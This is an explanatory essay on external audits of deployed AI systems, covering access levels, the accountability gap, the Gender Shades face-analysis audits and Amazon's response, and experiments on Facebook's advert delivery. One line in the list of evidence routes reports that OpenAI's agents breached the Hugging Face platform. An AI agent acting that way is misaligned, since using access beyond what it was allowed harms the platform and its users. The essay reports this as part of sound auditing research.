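# External audits of deployed AI systems: how they work and why they are hard to carry out

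## What an external audit is and why people ask for one

An external audit of an AI system is a systematic examination of that system by people who neither built it nor answer to those who did. The practice borrows from the way accountants audit company books, safety inspectors audit aircraft makers, and social scientists test employers for discrimination by sending them applicants who differ only in race or sex. Over the past decade or so, journalists, academics, campaign groups and regulators have used similar methods to examine software that scores criminal defendants, ranks job applicants, targets advertisements or answers questions in a chat window.

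In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) reviewed 341 academic studies along with practice in journalism, law, government and elsewhere. They count an assessment as an audit only if the assessor is separate from the engineering team, the target is specific, the expectations are explicit or implied, and the purpose is to hold someone accountable. By this definition, many tests of AI systems are not audits. Danaé Metaxa, who co-wrote the book *Auditing AI*, defines an audit more narrowly in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box*, as probing a system and measuring its outputs without seeing its internals. That describes most external audits, though some auditors have read source code.

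### Who audits, who pays and who may publish

An AI system usually has a developer, which builds it, and an operator, which uses it to make decisions. A court that buys risk scores from a software firm is an operator. The developer or the operator can be the auditee, the organisation whose system the auditor examines. Audits differ mainly in the auditor's relationship to the auditee.

| Kind of audit | Who examines the system | Who usually pays | Who decides what the public sees |
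|---|---|---|---|
| Internal (first-party) | Staff of the developer or operator | Their employer | Their employer |
| Contracted (second-party) | An outside firm or academics under contract | The auditee | Whoever the contract names, often the auditee |
| External (third-party) | Journalists, academics, campaign groups, regulators | Their own institution, donors or the state | The auditor |

Contracted audits cause most of the confusion. A contracted auditor can do careful work and still lose control of what the public learns from it. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) describes two such audits, both of companies that screen job candidates. At pymetrics, academics under contract examined the code, tested it on deliberately biased data and published their method and results. Pymetrics marketed the work as a "third-party audit", and other researchers objected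 in an open letter because the company had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors. HireVue hired the consultancy ORCAA, then required people to sign a non-disclosure agreement before reading the final report. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results.

Researchers disagree about what makes an auditor "external". In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) use "external" for an outsider hired by the auditee and "third-party" for one the auditee did not hire. Birhane and colleagues count any auditor with a contract as internal, including the "independent auditors" that large platforms must engage under the European Union's Digital Services Act. An audit by a hired firm can therefore be called external or internal, so it helps to check who signed the contract before relying on either label.

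An auditor with no contract may still lack independence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that train the most capable models, would bar auditors from holding a direct financial stake in the companies they assess, but acknowledges that they may still expect future work or continued access to depend on favourable findings. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) therefore considers whether evaluators can use their own judgement about methods, publish without undue influence, repeat the tests, and continue their work from year to year. Its example is a joint test of AI agents in 2025. Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing, annotated data in Kiswahili and was credited as a co-author. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running a model, so it is unclear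 whether Kenya could have repeated the test alone.

### What an auditor can see

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a system and see its outputs, as any ChatGPT user can. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) and activations (the values it computes on the way to an answer). Usually the auditor may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further, to see what changes.

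"Grey-box" access covers everything in between, and papers again define it differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a partial view of the model itself, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for the access a business has when it deploys somebody else's model, which includes logs, prompts and traces of an AI agent's actions but not the weights. An auditor may therefore have grey-box access in one sense but not the other.

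Much useful evidence comes from outside the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "outside-the-box" access for access to documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results. Outcome data, meaning records of what happened to people, matter just as much for systems that make predictions. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool sold by the firm Northpointe that scores defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. ProPublica found that the tool falsely flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants. It could not have found this by querying the tool alone, because identifying false flags requires knowing who went on to reoffend.

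Time also limits audits. Charnock and colleagues treat it as a separate dimension and note that the safety laboratory Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Cen and Alur argue that auditors should have at least black-box access, though they acknowledge that it gives no evidence about what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Auditors may need more access depending on the question they are asking, and researchers have begun to measure how much. Companies have legitimate reasons to be reluctant to grant it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that deeper access risks exposing trade secrets and personal information, and that even ordinary query access has let outsiders extract training data or build copies of a model.

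### Routes to evidence

In practice few outsiders get to pick a level of access. They take whichever route is open:

- Querying a product as a customer: for *Gender Shades*, researchers ran photographs through commercial face analysis products and counted the errors.
- Simulated users: an auditor opens accounts with invented profiles, known as sock puppets, and records what a feed shows to each.
- Scraped or donated data: a reporter collects public pages automatically, or volunteers hand over copies of what a platform showed them.
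- An operator's records: a hospital lets researchers compare an algorithm's scores with what later happened to its patients.
- Access granted by the company: three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating how its agents had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
- Access required by law: the Digital Services Act entitles researchers to certain data from very large platforms.

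The way auditors collect data affects both the strength of their evidence and the risk they take. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, ranks donated data above simulated users for studying a feed, because donors are real people with real histories. Scraping often breaches a website's terms of service, and some American courts have read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as making such a breach a crime. In 2020 a federal court held that research into algorithmic discrimination does not violate the act, but a journalist whom Costanza-Chock and colleagues interviewed afterwards still called the law a "specter" over the work.

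### The accountability gap

The accountability gap arises when a system does harm and nobody can both establish that harm and make the responsible organisation answer for it. Outsiders often cannot establish what a system does, and when they can, nobody is obliged to act on the finding. Solving one of these problems can leave the other unsolved.

In a field scan, Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked auditors what access they lacked and whether auditees acted on their findings. The researchers listed 438 people at 189 organisations whose work involved or related to AI audits, interviewed ten leading figures and sent a survey to all 189 organisations. Of the 152 people who replied, 56 had taken part in an audit. Forty-three auditors answered the questions about what they lacked. Forty per cent of them could not get the access they needed to the system's outputs or decisions, and 42% could not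 get reports of harm filed after deployment. Sixty-five per cent of auditors had no commitment from the auditee to fix what they found within a set time, and 80% had recommended changes that the auditee never made.

Little of this work reached the public. Of 43 auditors asked for a link to their audit process, seven supplied documentation and four supplied results. Several cited client confidentiality as a reason for not sharing. Respondents of all kinds supported making audits a legal requirement, with 95 per cent in favour, but they disagreed about whether it should cover every AI system or only high-stakes ones. Formal accreditation of auditors was among their lowest priorities.

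These figures date from 2022, before the public release of ChatGPT, when New York City had passed its law on hiring software but not yet begun to apply it. The sample was also small and skewed toward the United States, with ninety respondents from there and one each from Africa, Asia and South America. Any percentage for a single type of auditor is based on about a dozen people.

Later, narrower studies give little sign of a settled profession. For *Audit Cards* (2025), Staufer and colleagues interviewed ten experts, who said that people still judge evaluators mainly by reputation and that companies grant access to proprietary models only if they choose to. For *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), Davis, Martin and Moon screened 4,259 documents and kept the 58 on how AI systems interact with other components and their surroundings. Nearly two-thirds of those propose a way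 of auditing instead of applying an existing one.

Birhane and colleagues found that only some audits led to consequences. Academic audits of products rarely included a demand for change, and the word "accountability" appeared in 14% of their abstracts. Some of the clearest results came from Foxglove, a British non-profit that brings legal challenges against governments and technology companies, which must respond to a lawsuit but not to a conference paper. Foxglove's work helped end the Home Office's use of an algorithm for sorting visa applications.

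### The argument for external audits

The argument for external audits starts with the fact that the people an AI system harms are often not its customers. Northpointe's customers were courts, and the customers of a hiring tool are employers. Defendants and job applicants did not choose these products, so they cannot punish a bad one by switching to a competitor. This premise is weaker for chatbots, whose users can leave. But each user sees only their own conversations and may never notice a fault that shows up across thousands of conversations.

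The next premise is that developers have little reason to look for faults or publish them. Sometimes the fault is the reason they built the system. HASTAC's review of *Auditing AI* (2026) describes the case of SABRE, a booking system that American Airlines built and travel agents used. Rival airlines complained that it seemed to exclude their flights. In 1983 American's president, Robert Crandall, told the US Civil Aeronautics Board that preferential display of its own flights was "the competitive raison d'etre for having created the system".

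More often, companies avoid examining their own systems out of legal caution. Several people in the field scan described company lawyers who would rather not know. Meredith Whittaker, then of the AI Now Institute, attributed this to "maintaining plausible deniability around harm". Competition also discourages self-examination. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes a race in which companies put release ahead of careful evaluation. These incentives are typical, but some companies do examine their own systems. In 2018 Amazon was reported to have abandoned a hiring algorithm after its own review found that it discriminated against women.

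The argument for external audits also depends on the claim that nobody should take a developer's word unchecked. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, complained at a workshop, reported on by Stanford HAI, that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Volkswagen gave grounds for such suspicion in another industry when it engineered its diesel cars to pass emissions tests. Cen and Alur compare AI developers to American carmakers, which verify their own fuel economy figures and then face audits by the Environmental Protection Agency. Even the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts that third-party assessments may help to confirm safety claims, provided that companies use them "where appropriate". Much of the disagreement is therefore about who decides when an outside check is appropriate.

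If all this is right, someone without a stake in the result should examine the system, but not every outsider is suitable. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) repeats a warning about "audit-washing", in which powerful organisations use audits to look accountable without being accountable. A weak audit of this kind may be worse than none, because it gives people a reason to stop asking questions.

### The case for internal audits, and the reply

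*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, makes the best-known case for internal audits. It argues that external auditors typically see only a system's outputs, because companies protect training data and intermediate models as trade secrets. They also tend to arrive after release, when the system has already harmed people, whereas employees can examine the data and models and act before launch.

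The paper sets out a five-stage audit procedure. Auditors define the audit's purpose and principles, map who is involved and what could fail, collect the documents, test the system, and then weigh the results and agree on a plan to reduce the risks. The paper applies this procedure to two imaginary clients. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile. The audit finds that it works less well for some groups, so the team might retrain the model on more varied faces. The other wants software to screen reports of child abuse, where a false alarm can separate a family and a missed case can lead to a child's death. That audit might end with the team cancelling the project. An outsider who can only query a finished product has no comparable chance to stop a project.

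In the field scan, no internal auditor reported lacking data or technical access, while 58% of contracted auditors and 50% of external auditors did.

Raji and colleagues, who propose internal audits, acknowledge that the auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine and that the audit can turn into reputation management. They present internal audits as a complement to external ones, partly because the paperwork gives outsiders something to inspect. Both clients in the paper are invented, so it cannot show what managers do when an audit recommends dropping a profitable product.

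Advocates of external audits reply that outsiders can be given access early enough. A company can invite them in before release, as some AI developers now do for tests of dangerous capabilities, or a law can require it. But no similar arrangement can make employees independent of their employer. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) add in *Outsider Oversight* that conflicts of interest have compromised auditors in other industries when the organizations being audited chose or paid them. This is one reason some proposals call for a public board to oversee AI auditors. Raji is the lead author of both papers, which conflict less than their titles suggest.

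The reply seems only partly right to people who echo others' defense of internal audits, because a company sets the terms of any access it grants.

An outsider who wants to see a model's internals before release has to negotiate access with the company, which can set the questions, the hours and the rules on publication. A legal right of access removes the need to negotiate, but it creates some security risk for the company and takes up some of its staff's time.

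### Audits as information

Diakopoulos, writing in November 2026, stresses that an audit guarantees nothing, even if the auditor is independent, gets the evidence and publishes the results. An audit produces information, which courts, regulators or citizens' groups must then understand and apply. Audit quality matters partly because the fewer faults a company can find in the method, the less room it has to dispute what the results mean.

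ProPublica had shown which defendants were more often wrongly flagged as likely to reoffend. Northpointe responded by appealing to a different standard of fairness, calibration, under which a given score should mean the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. The dispute then shifted to whether false alarms were the right thing to measure. As Vadlamani and colleagues observe, analysts who start from different standards can reach opposite conclusions from the same data.

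## Gender Shades: naming the companies whose products failed

In April and May 2017, Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research tested three commercial products that guess from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman. The products were sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product is called Face++. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) named the companies and reported that all three products made most of their mistakes on darker-skinned women. In August 2018, Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji of the University of Toronto tested the products again. Comparing the two tests gives some evidence on whether publicly naming companies makes them repair their products.

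Gebru's job at Microsoft makes it awkward to call the study an external audit, since the company's product was among those tested and performed best. But other researchers could check the work, because the photographs came from government websites, anyone could buy the products, and the paper explained how to rebuild the test.

### A benchmark of parliamentarians

Buolamwini told Congress in *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)* (2019) that facial analysis software had failed to detect her face until she put on a white mask. To find out whether such products failed dark-skinned people systematically, she and Gebru needed a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of photographs with known answers. The existing benchmarks were unsuitable because most of the people in them were lighter-skinned: 86.2% in Adience and 79.6% in IJB-A, which an American government agency had released as a geographically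 diverse set. Only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, or about 22 out of 500, were darker-skinned women, so a product could get every one of them wrong and still score above 95%.

The auditors therefore built their own, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Parliamentarians are public figures, and their governments post the portraits under permissive licences. Women held a large share of the seats in these six parliaments, and the countries' populations have skin colours towards opposite ends of the human range.

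A dermatologist assigned each face one of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, a scale that doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The auditors counted types I to III as lighter and types IV to VI as darker, so a label that was off by one type would put a face in the wrong group only if it confused types III and IV. They preferred skin type to race because racial categories differ between countries and each covers many shades. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the benchmark, darker-skinned men 25.0%, lighter-skinned women 23.3% and lighter-skinned men 30.3%.

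Photo quality could still have explained the higher error rates on darker faces, because nearly all of those faces came from African parliaments and nearly all the lighter ones from Nordic parliaments, whose portraits tended to be sharper and more uniform. To check, the auditors looked separately at the 437 South Africans, whose portraits were consistent and who included both darker- and lighter-skinned people. Microsoft's product got 23.8% of the darker-skinned women wrong and made no other mistakes. IBM's got 33.1% of them wrong and Face++ 36.0%. The South African set included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, but the pattern matched the full benchmark.

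Buolamwini and Gebru did not conclude that skin colour itself caused the errors. Darker skin may go together with face shapes, or with ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that were rare in the companies' training photographs.

### Error rates for four groups

The calculation is simple. For any subgroup S, the error rate is:

err(S) = faces in S that the product labelled wrongly ÷ faces in S that the product labelled at all

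The error gap is the highest of the four subgroup error rates minus the lowest. The calculation excludes photographs in which the product fails to find a face. Buolamwini's experience with the white mask would not have counted as an error, so the audit may make a product that often fails to detect dark faces look more accurate than it is.

These were the error rates in 2017, in per cent:

| Product | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
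|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Darker-skinned women accounted for between 61% and 72% of each product's errors. An audit that looked only at sex or only at skin type would have understated the problem. Face++ misclassified 21.3% of all women and 16.5% of all darker-skinned people, but 34.5% of darker-skinned women. It was slightly more accurate on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men.

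The portraits were also easy material, with even lighting and people facing the camera. The auditors expected higher error rates on everyday photographs.

### Testing the product as a customer

All three companies sold their software through an application programming interface (API), which lets a developer building an app send a photograph to the company's servers and get back a label. The auditors posed as a developer. They called the method a "carrier puppet", a variant of the sock puppet, because a developer who buys a faulty classifier carries its faults into the app the public uses.

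This approach required nobody's permission, and using the products as advertised reduced the legal risk of breaching terms of service. It also let the auditors test the classifier directly. If they had tested a finished app, they could not have told whether an error came from the classifier or from something the app's developer had added.

As customers, the auditors could show that the products failed and for whom, but they could learn little about why. None of the companies' documentation described the training data or reported accuracy on an existing gender benchmark, and the terms of use for Face++ disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. The auditors also could not see which apps relied on the products or whether a wrong label had harmed anyone.

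### A private warning, then publication

The auditors borrowed a publishing practice from computer security, where a researcher who finds a software flaw usually tells the maker first and publishes after a fixed period, whether or not the maker has fixed it. On 19 December 2017 the auditors sent Microsoft, IBM and Megvii a version of the paper that did not name any company. On 9 February 2018, 52 days later, *The New York Times* reported the results and named the companies. The auditors presented the paper at an academic conference on 24 February, and Buolamwini showed IBM's updated results alongside the original ones.

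Gender Shades named several companies to put both public and competitive pressure on them. Earlier audits had often hidden the vendors' names, which left the public with no company to press, or had examined a single company, which gave its rivals no reason to react. If an audit ranks three competitors, each can expect the others to advertise an improvement, and a ranking is also easier for journalists to report. The threat of losing customers to a rival is more credible when they can switch, as developers can between APIs that do much the same job. The people in the photographs can't choose which API is used, so naming companies helps them only if the developers care about the failures.

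### The re-audit of August 2018

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test on the three named products and added two that *Gender Shades* had not covered. Amazon sold one of these, Rekognition, to police forces among others. The other came from Kairos, a small face recognition company. All five products faced the same portraits on 21 August 2018. Rates are in per cent and gaps in percentage points:

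| Company | Named in February 2018 | Overall error, 2018 | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same, 2018 | Error gap, 2017 | Error gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 0.5 | 20.8 | 1.52 | 20.8 | 1.52 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 1.6 | 34.5 | 4.1 | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 4.4 | 34.7 | 16.97 | 34.4 | 16.71 |
| Kairos | No | 6.60 | not measured | 22.50 | not measured | 22.50 |
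| Amazon | No | 8.66 | not measured | 31.37 | not measured | 31.37 |

All three named companies had released new versions that narrowed the gap. Microsoft had almost closed it, but IBM had only halved it, and its product still misclassified about one in six darker-skinned women. Every product's overall error also fell, so the companies had not improved accuracy for darker-skinned women by reducing it for other people.

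Amazon's result shows how an average can hide a high error rate in a subgroup. Its product's overall error rate was 8.66%, but the rate for darker-skinned women was 31.37%. They made up 21.3% of the benchmark, so that group accounted for 0.213 × 31.37, or about 6.7, of the 8.66 points. The other 78.7% of people accounted for the remaining 2 points or so, which means their error rate was only about 2.5%. The average therefore depends on who is in the test as well as on how well the product works. If Amazon's product had kept those two rates on a benchmark with as few darker-skinned women as IJB-A, its overall error rate would have been below 4%.

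### Whether naming made the difference

The named companies' products ended up performing much better than those of the unnamed companies, with the partial exception of IBM's. The comparison doesn't show that naming caused the whole difference.

Nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so the auditors accepted that they could not tell how fast the unnamed companies had improved. Those companies might have started out worse and improved just as fast as the named ones. The sample was also small, with three named companies and two unnamed ones, and the auditors had picked both groups deliberately. They picked Kairos because it had engaged publicly with *Gender Shades*, which means the first audit had already affected it to some extent.

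Amazon had also faced outside scrutiny before the re-audit. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran the faces of all 535 members of Congress through Rekognition, which mistook 28 of them for criminal suspects, as Gizmodo Australia reported. Amazon's response, *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (Wood, 2018), is dated 27 July, less than four weeks before the re-audit, so Amazon had little time to change the product. The ACLU had also tested face matching, not gender classification.

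The dates also make it hard to separate the effect of naming from that of the private warning. IBM released its new version 66 days after the December notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190. IBM's release came only two weeks after the newspaper story, so it had probably started work before anyone named it in public. It may have been responding to the prospect of bad publicity, the technical information in the paper, or both. The press coverage arrived with the naming, so the audit cannot show whether naming would have had any effect without it.

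Even the pattern of improvement doesn't show whether the companies made a targeted repair or improved their products generally. Error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and by at most 0.3 points for lighter-skinned men. But no product had misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men in 2017, so a general improvement would also have shown up mainly among darker-skinned women.

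IBM and Microsoft both cited *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions, which is the most direct evidence of its influence. The audit seems to have prompted them to work on this fault when they did. We don't know how much they would have improved anyway. A better experiment would have measured all five products in 2017 and then named some of them at random.

A company's public statements were a poor guide to how its product performed. Microsoft declined to comment for Insurance Journal's April 2019 story *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath*, and Megvii did not return messages, yet they had improved their products the most. IBM had talked to Buolamwini and praised the relationship, but its product had the widest remaining gap of the three. The founder of Kairos wrote an article about how personally he took the issue, while his company's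 product misclassified more than a fifth of darker-skinned women. Megvii may have said more in Chinese, but the auditors had searched only English-language sources.

### Fitting the benchmark

A company can also tune its software to the faces in the test, which improves its score without improving the product much. Engineers call this overfitting. The auditors had not given the benchmark to the companies or the public before the re-audit, but the paper contained enough detail for anyone to rebuild it, and IBM tested its new version on a replica.

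IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while the auditors found 16.97%. The difference comes largely from which labels each side counted. IBM's software attaches a confidence score to each label, and IBM counted only labels with a score above 99%. The auditors counted the label with the highest score, however low that score was.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the software labels 100 women. It is more than 99% confident about 60 of them and gets 2 of those wrong, and it gets 15 of the other 40 wrong. IBM's method counts only the confident labels, so it gives an error rate of 2 out of 60, or 3.3%. The auditors' method counts every label and gives 17 out of 100, or 17%. The 2017 test had shown that IBM's confidence scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people but ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women, so a high threshold tends to remove the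 women whom the software handles worst. IBM's figure is relevant to a developer who discards every uncertain label and has another way of handling those people, but much less so to one who uses every label.

Later tests on new faces give a better idea of how much the companies had repaired. *Saving Face* (2020) examined face analysis products on several tasks and found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest disparities in gender classification, the task on which auditors had publicly criticised them. That result is evidence that the companies had not merely fitted their products to the parliamentarians' photos. Large disparities remained on other tasks, which suggests that the companies repaired only what outsiders had measured. Amazon's improvement is also consistent with the company having responded to being named, although the timing, discussed below, is unclear.

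The repair did not reach every face, even for gender. Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Global North Stereotype*, tested the Amazon, Microsoft and Megvii products on 6,579 photographs of professional cricketers. On CelebSET, an older set of celebrity photographs, the difference in accuracy between men and women was under one point for all three. The cricketers produced a very different result. These are the percentages of women whom each product classified correctly:

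| Product | Women from Australia, New Zealand, England and South Africa | Women from India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and the West Indies |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 96.3 | 88.4 |
| Amazon | 95.4 | 82.1 |
| Face++ | 89.7 | 61.3 |

All three products classified at least 98.8% of the men in each region correctly. Face++ misclassified about 39% of the women from the second group of countries, a higher error rate than it had on darker-skinned women in 2017. The two tests used different photographs, so this does not show that the product got worse. The sample contained only 369 women from those countries, and Jaiswal and colleagues sorted people by country, not by skin type. Still, the gap of 38.5 points between men and women from South Asia and the West Indies shows that the company had not solved the general problem. *Two-Face* (2021) had already concluded from the varying results of earlier tests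 that outsiders need to repeat such audits regularly.

### Amazon's objections and the reply

Amazon disputed the re-audit the day after its publication in January 2019. Matt Wood, general manager of artificial intelligence at Amazon Web Services, made several objections in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*:

- The auditors had tested facial analysis, which guesses attributes such as sex or whether someone is smiling. Police use facial recognition, which looks for a match between two faces and relies on different technology and training data.
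- They had not disclosed a confidence threshold. Amazon recommends 99% when police use facial recognition.
- They had tested an old version, and Amazon had made significant improvements in November 2018.
- Amazon's own test of gender classification, on more than 12,000 images of men and women from six ethnic groups, had found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups.

Wood added that Amazon had been unable to reproduce the results and that the researchers had not accepted its offers to collaborate. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, supported the distinction between the two technologies in its *Note to Press* (2019) and complained that nearly all press coverage had confused them.

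In April 2019, about two dozen researchers replied with an open letter calling on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to the police. Gebru signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio, who had just won the Turing Award, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at Amazon. According to VentureBeat, they argued that many specialists see analysis and recognition as closely related and that developers can train analysis models on recognition data, so bias in one is a reason to worry about the other. DevClass reported that they also said Raji and Buolamwini had wanted to show the need for testing by subgroup.

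Amazon was right that the 31% error rate was for guessing sex, and anyone who quoted it as an error rate for identifying suspects was wrong. Its other objections are weaker. Amazon recommended the 99% threshold for police searches, which Wood said the auditors had not tested. The version they tested was out of date by January 2019, as Amazon complained, but it was the one Amazon was selling when they tested it in August 2018. Amazon released the November update after the ACLU's test and before the auditors published, so its later good results on gender may owe more to the ACLU, or to routine development, than to the re-audit.

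Amazon's own test did not settle the dispute. Wood gave no error rates, so outsiders could not verify the result, and he grouped people by ethnicity. Buolamwini and Gebru had avoided ethnic labels because a set of lighter-skinned African Americans would not show how a product treats darker-skinned ones.

In December 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, reported on recognition itself. It had tested 189 algorithms, a majority of the industry's, on whether two photographs show the same person. A false positive, in which the software declares two different people to be the same, can let a stranger into an account or make an innocent person a suspect. Depending on the algorithm, false positives were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, and African American women often had the highest rates. The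 researchers had been right to suspect that recognition had a similar problem. But NIST did not establish an error rate for Rekognition, which Wood had said customers could not download to test outside Amazon's cloud.

### Police sales and Flickr photographs

Buolamwini asked for more than better classifiers. In her testimony to Congress in May 2019, she described facial recognition as one of a wider family of facial analysis technologies and asked for a moratorium on police use. She warned that software can do harm even when it works, because correctly identifying skin type or sex can help the police profile people.

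Campaigners and politicians used the audit to make that argument. Amazon shareholders cited it in a letter asking the company to stop selling face recognition to the police, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to the FBI and two other federal agencies. San Francisco banned the city's own use of the technology in May 2019.

In June 2020, during the anti-racism protests that followed the killing of George Floyd, all three large American companies in the re-audit stopped or limited sales to the police. IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until a federal law regulated the technology. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, note that many organisations referred to *Gender Shades* when they adopted such moratoriums. But the companies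 acted when they did because of the protests. More than two years had passed since the first audit, and Microsoft withdrew from police sales even though its accuracy gap on the photos of parliamentarians had almost vanished.

The audit also made the companies want more photographs. IBM, Microsoft and Kairos all blamed unrepresentative training data, and the obvious remedy was to add pictures of the people it had left out. In 2019 IBM released a million images, meant to represent the diversity of human faces, which it had taken from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Users had uploaded them under Creative Commons licences, which allow others to reuse a picture, but they had not agreed to help train face recognition. An error gap doesn't measure whether people consented, and a company can narrow the gap by collecting more photographs without asking.

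### Naming in other campaigns

Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns to stop the use of an algorithm, including campaigns outside face analysis. Of these, 24 had succeeded somewhere. Organisations responded sooner when criticism spread widely. When users complained that Zoom's virtual backgrounds worked less well for people with darker skin, Zoom did not respond until one complaint went viral. It then invited the user who posted it to a private call. The user was satisfied, but the public never learned what Zoom had promised. Across the 40 cases, organisations were less likely to fix or abandon a system when they dealt with a critic in private.

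Most of the organisations that abandoned an algorithm did so by choice, and campaigns that relied on a court or regulator generally took years, so naming companies is clearly faster. But the researchers chose cases with enough public documentation to reconstruct a timeline, which favours campaigns that attracted attention. Critics may also attract more attention when the fault is serious or easy to demonstrate, and organisations might have responded quickly to such faults anyway.

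Mandatory disclosure has had mixed results in other industries. *Outsider Oversight* cites one study in which food businesses complied better with safety rules once the authorities had to publish inspection results, and others in which similar schemes had no effect. An audit that gets no early response may still have an effect later, since Birhane and colleagues found that the effects of product audits usually emerge gradually and are rarely obvious at publication.

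## Facebook's advertising system: auditing a platform that objects

An advertising platform chooses which members of an advertiser's audience will see an advert, and the people it leaves out never find out. Outsiders therefore can't check its individual decisions the way auditors of face analysis products could, by submitting a photograph and checking whether the answer was right. Researchers instead bought adverts themselves and compared who received them. Facebook, whose parent company was renamed Meta in 2021, has allowed these purchases but blocked researchers who collected adverts from users' own screens.

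### Who sees an advert

An advertiser starts by choosing an audience, for example all adults in one state. In 2016 ProPublica's reporters placed housing adverts that excluded people by "ethnic affinity". Facebook later settled several lawsuits by ending the use of age, sex and postcode to target adverts for housing, jobs and credit.

The platform controls the next step, delivery. Whenever Facebook has space to show a user an advert, it runs an auction among the adverts aimed at that user. The highest bid doesn't always win, because Facebook also considers the advert's quality and how likely it thinks the user is to respond. If it expects more clicks from men, the advert will tend to win more auctions to reach men, even if the advertiser asked to reach everyone.

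In March 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) accused Facebook of housing discrimination. Facebook replied that HUD had "no evidence" that Facebook's delivery system played a part. Outsiders could not easily supply that evidence. An advert may reach mostly men because more men are online at the time or because other advertisers have bid up the price of reaching women, and Facebook does not publish the data needed to tell these explanations apart.

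### Adverts that differ in one feature

*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) separated them by experiment. The researchers registered as an ordinary advertiser and spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of adverts. In a typical test, they ran several adverts at the same time, with the same budget, aimed at the same audience or at equivalent audiences drawn at random, and varied one feature between them. The time of day and competition from other advertisers affected all the adverts alike, so any difference in who saw them had to come from the feature the researchers had varied.

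When the researchers varied only the daily budget, between $1 and $50, the audience was more than 55% men at the lowest budget and less than 45% men at the highest. This fits the explanation that women cost more to reach, so an advertiser with a small budget loses the auctions for them.

The picture had a much larger effect on who saw an advert. The audience for a bodybuilding advert was over 75% men and the audience for a cosmetics advert was over 90% women, although the researchers had asked for adults of both sexes. When they removed the pictures and text and left only the web links, the audiences were 48% men for bodybuilding and 40% men for cosmetics. When they swapped the pictures on running adverts, the audiences reversed within an hour, while the rates at which men and women clicked barely changed.

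That suggested that Facebook's software was classifying the pictures itself instead of relying on who clicked. To test this, the researchers made pictures 98% transparent, so that a person saw a white square but the file still contained the image. They aimed the adverts at all American adults. The audience was roughly 60% men for adverts with hidden "masculine" pictures and about 45% men for those with hidden "feminine" ones. Users could not see the pictures, so they could not have caused this difference.

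### Working out race from location

Facebook told advertisers the sex and region of the people who saw an advert but not their race. To infer race, Ali and colleagues uploaded a target audience of names from North Carolina's public voter records, which list race. They included only white voters from some regions, such as the area around Raleigh, and only Black voters from others, such as the area around Charlotte. If Facebook reported that someone in the Raleigh area had seen the advert, that person was probably white. The researchers excluded the deliveries outside the chosen regions, about a tenth of the total.

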